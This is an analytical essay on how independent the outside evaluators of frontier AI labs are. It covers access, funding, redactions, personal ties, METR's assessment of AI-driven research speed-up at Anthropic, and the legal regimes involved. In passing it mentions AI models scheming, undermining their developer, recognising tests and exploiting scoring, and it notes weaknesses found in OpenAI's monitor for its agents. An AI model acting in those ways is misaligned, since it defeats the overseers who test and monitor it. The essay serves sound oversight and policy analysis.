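OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed.

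Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms for Apollo. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team removed one type of conversation from a test. To publish that, Apollo would have to find the gap in the data or ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so.

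Transluce has published the fullest terms for an outside evaluation, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results about such models. If Apollo is right that much of the danger arises before release, this restriction keeps outsiders from seeing the findings they most need. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version of Transluce's report.

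Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said evaluators learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

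### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test frontier models, usually before release and under voluntary agreements with the developers. Taxpayers fund them, so neither depends on fees from the companies.

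Outside evaluators depend on companies for access, and sometimes to make their findings public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models. The British institute also publishes its own research.

A government tester can be independent of the company it is testing and still have reasons to prefer one result. In 2025 Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their technology in public services, and it hopes AI companies will invest there. The same year, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The criticisms may well be right, but CAISI's parent department also promotes American industry.

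This table scores each arrangement on the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for independent checking, and on three other qualities. The scores are rough judgements, and independence here means independence from the developer.

| Evaluator | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Access | Freedom to publish | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | High in AI research |
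| METR at OpenAI | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High in AI research |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High in deception by models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | High | Medium | High | Medium | Low | High in testing methods |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Low | Low | Low | High | Medium | High in models' inner workings |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High in AI and security |
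| CAISI | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High in AI and security |

None of the embedded teams scores high on managerial independence, because the company decides what they may see and can choose not to invite them back. Their expertise is mostly in AI. Evaluating a model's medical advice or its knowledge of viruses requires other specialists, and Anthropic has engaged SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, to evaluate its models.

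### Payments, products and friendships

METR and Transluce take no payment for their embedded work, although the companies supply free computing. METR can afford this because donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. But it still depends on the companies, because its standing comes partly from seeing what other outsiders can't, and it would lose that access if they stopped inviting it.

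Apollo advertises its own monitoring software, Watcher, on its website. One of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to judge whether OpenAI would detect a model's attempts to undermine the company. Apollo could gain by finding OpenAI's existing monitoring tools inadequate, or by pleasing OpenAI as a possible customer. Nothing suggests that it has done either. Apollo has also previously tested OpenAI's methods of training models not to scheme. If its advice shaped those methods, it will now partly be reviewing its own work.

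Goodfire is the least independent of the four. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that helps debug a training run is one of the builders, and somebody else should judge the resulting model.

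Personal ties are harder to assess. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also worked at OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

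Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw, and that METR might not be able to send anyone if it followed the same rules. He also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR, whereas bank supervisors have authority under the law.

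According to Curi, people at AI companies reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the work. This resembles the case for letting clinician-developers review other hospitals' models. It is a fair argument about skill, but it doesn't address the concern about friendship. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which make it less likely that evaluators will assess a company they are about to join. These measures do little about ties between people who share a house or beliefs. Adding a few evaluators from outside this circle would help more.

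### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what embedded evaluators can do. METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems can increasingly build their successors, capabilities might outrun the methods for controlling them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They used AI models that Anthropic provided for free, mostly to analyse data, although IEEE 1012 encourages checkers to use their own tools where possible.

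METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When models from all developers were included, progress was only 1.4 times as fast. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

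METR also compared these findings with Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had access to a private version. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

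The public wording may have been true. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. But a reader of the August report would have thought that Anthropic was well below two, when the company's own estimate was close to two and very uncertain.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it had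 observed.

METR had criticised Anthropic before getting this much access. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR then published a second version of the review, covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Access grew quickly over the autumn, as the next table shows.

| METR's work, by publication date | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
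|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Anthropic's answers and benchmark scores, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |

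METR (2026) gives the terms for the September evaluation, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give those for the October review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the terms for the AI R&D assessment. In that assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

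The access clearly helped, because nobody who had only the public report could have discovered that the private one was less certain. METR's researchers also seem to have changed their minds, since *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they had not expected a large acceleration. That makes it less likely that they found only what they set out to find.

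The case is a weaker test of independence because METR's main finding agreed with what Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was already telling the public. He had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR published a criticism of Anthropic while working in its offices, but a report that the company had ignored a serious danger would test the arrangement far more, and no embedded evaluator has yet published one.

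The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which METR acknowledged had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, readers could see why evaluations of Epic's sepsis model gave different results. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly because this lets other scientists evaluate the evaluators and makes overly friendly ones easier to spot. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

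Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Publishing exactly how a company sped up its research could help its competitors do the same, which is the danger the assessment was about. The redactions are also convenient for a company with trade secrets, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed, though a second reader with access to everything could. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the material. In METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions had mattered little to the conclusions, with some exceptions that METR noted. They may matter more as the findings become more important.

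### What the law requires

No US federal law requires developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. In October, a Lawfare analysis described the result as a licensing system in practice. Companies including Anthropic have also pledged to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Henry Papadatos, executive director of the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts were good but depended only on the companies' goodwill.

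California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by disclosing that none did. An earlier bill would have required annual audits by third parties, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to appoint independent external evaluators with expertise in testing models and in the relevant risk area, such as biology. They don't have to do this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and find nobody qualified. The code is voluntary, but the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate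 a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers were due to apply from August 2026, and they give evaluators access that the company can't withdraw, which METR lacks.

In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

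That reply didn't concern licences. Without them, a developer could look for a lenient evaluator, and nobody could bar a bad one from working. But licensing needs agreed standards of competence, which don't exist yet, and strict early rules might exclude small groups that are good at finding faults. Whether or not licensing is a good idea, Anthropic was helping to draft the rules on who may evaluate it.

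### Candidates for the job

Company staff know the most and see problems first. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the greatest expertise and understand what they are asked to do under the government's framework. Anthropic's private report supports the claim about knowledge, because its staff had estimated the acceleration quite accurately before METR arrived. But the report is also the best argument against relying on company staff, because they had recorded their doubts and the public version left most of those doubts out.

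**Embedded assessors** can find faults that staff have missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. But the company chooses its assessors, and they may come to see its problems as its staff do. Giving assessors deep access also creates another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

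**Government bodies** can read material that no company would publish, and lawmakers can give them the power to demand it. They don't need a company's money or invitation. But a new minister can change their priorities or budget, and a government that wants its own companies to win may not want bad news about them. They also compete for staff with companies that pay much more. If a government institute had read METR's unredacted evidence, it could have told the public whether the conclusions followed from it, without revealing anything useful to other developers.

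**Licensed auditors** would have duties that outlast any one client. They could lose the right to practise if they approved a dangerous model, which is a stronger reason for care than reputation alone. However, clients would probably pay their fees, as they do in accounting. Auditors also check claims against a standard, and Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify. She thinks the field needs investigations that produce new evidence, more like science than auditing. Licensing may therefore work sooner for narrow questions, such as whether a company kept a monitoring system switched on.

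Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. This follows the rule that builders may check any system but their own, and no other outsiders would know better where to look for problems. But rivals could also copy one another's methods, and it would be safer to let them propose difficult tests than to let them decide whether a model passes.

Domain experts without company ties can judge things that AI researchers can't, such as whether a laboratory protocol would work or whether a patient could safely follow a piece of advice. Their careers in medicine or biology don't depend on good relations with AI companies. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. These experts know their own fields, but most have never studied how a model might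 recognise a test or exploit its scoring.

Independent domain experts are becoming scarcer as companies hire them to write tests such as HealthBench or answers for training. Those who remain could work with technical evaluators. For example, emergency doctors could write cases from their own patients' records, using scans to settle the diagnoses. A government institute could then run an unreleased model on those cases without showing them to the developer in advance or needing the doctors to work in the developer's office.
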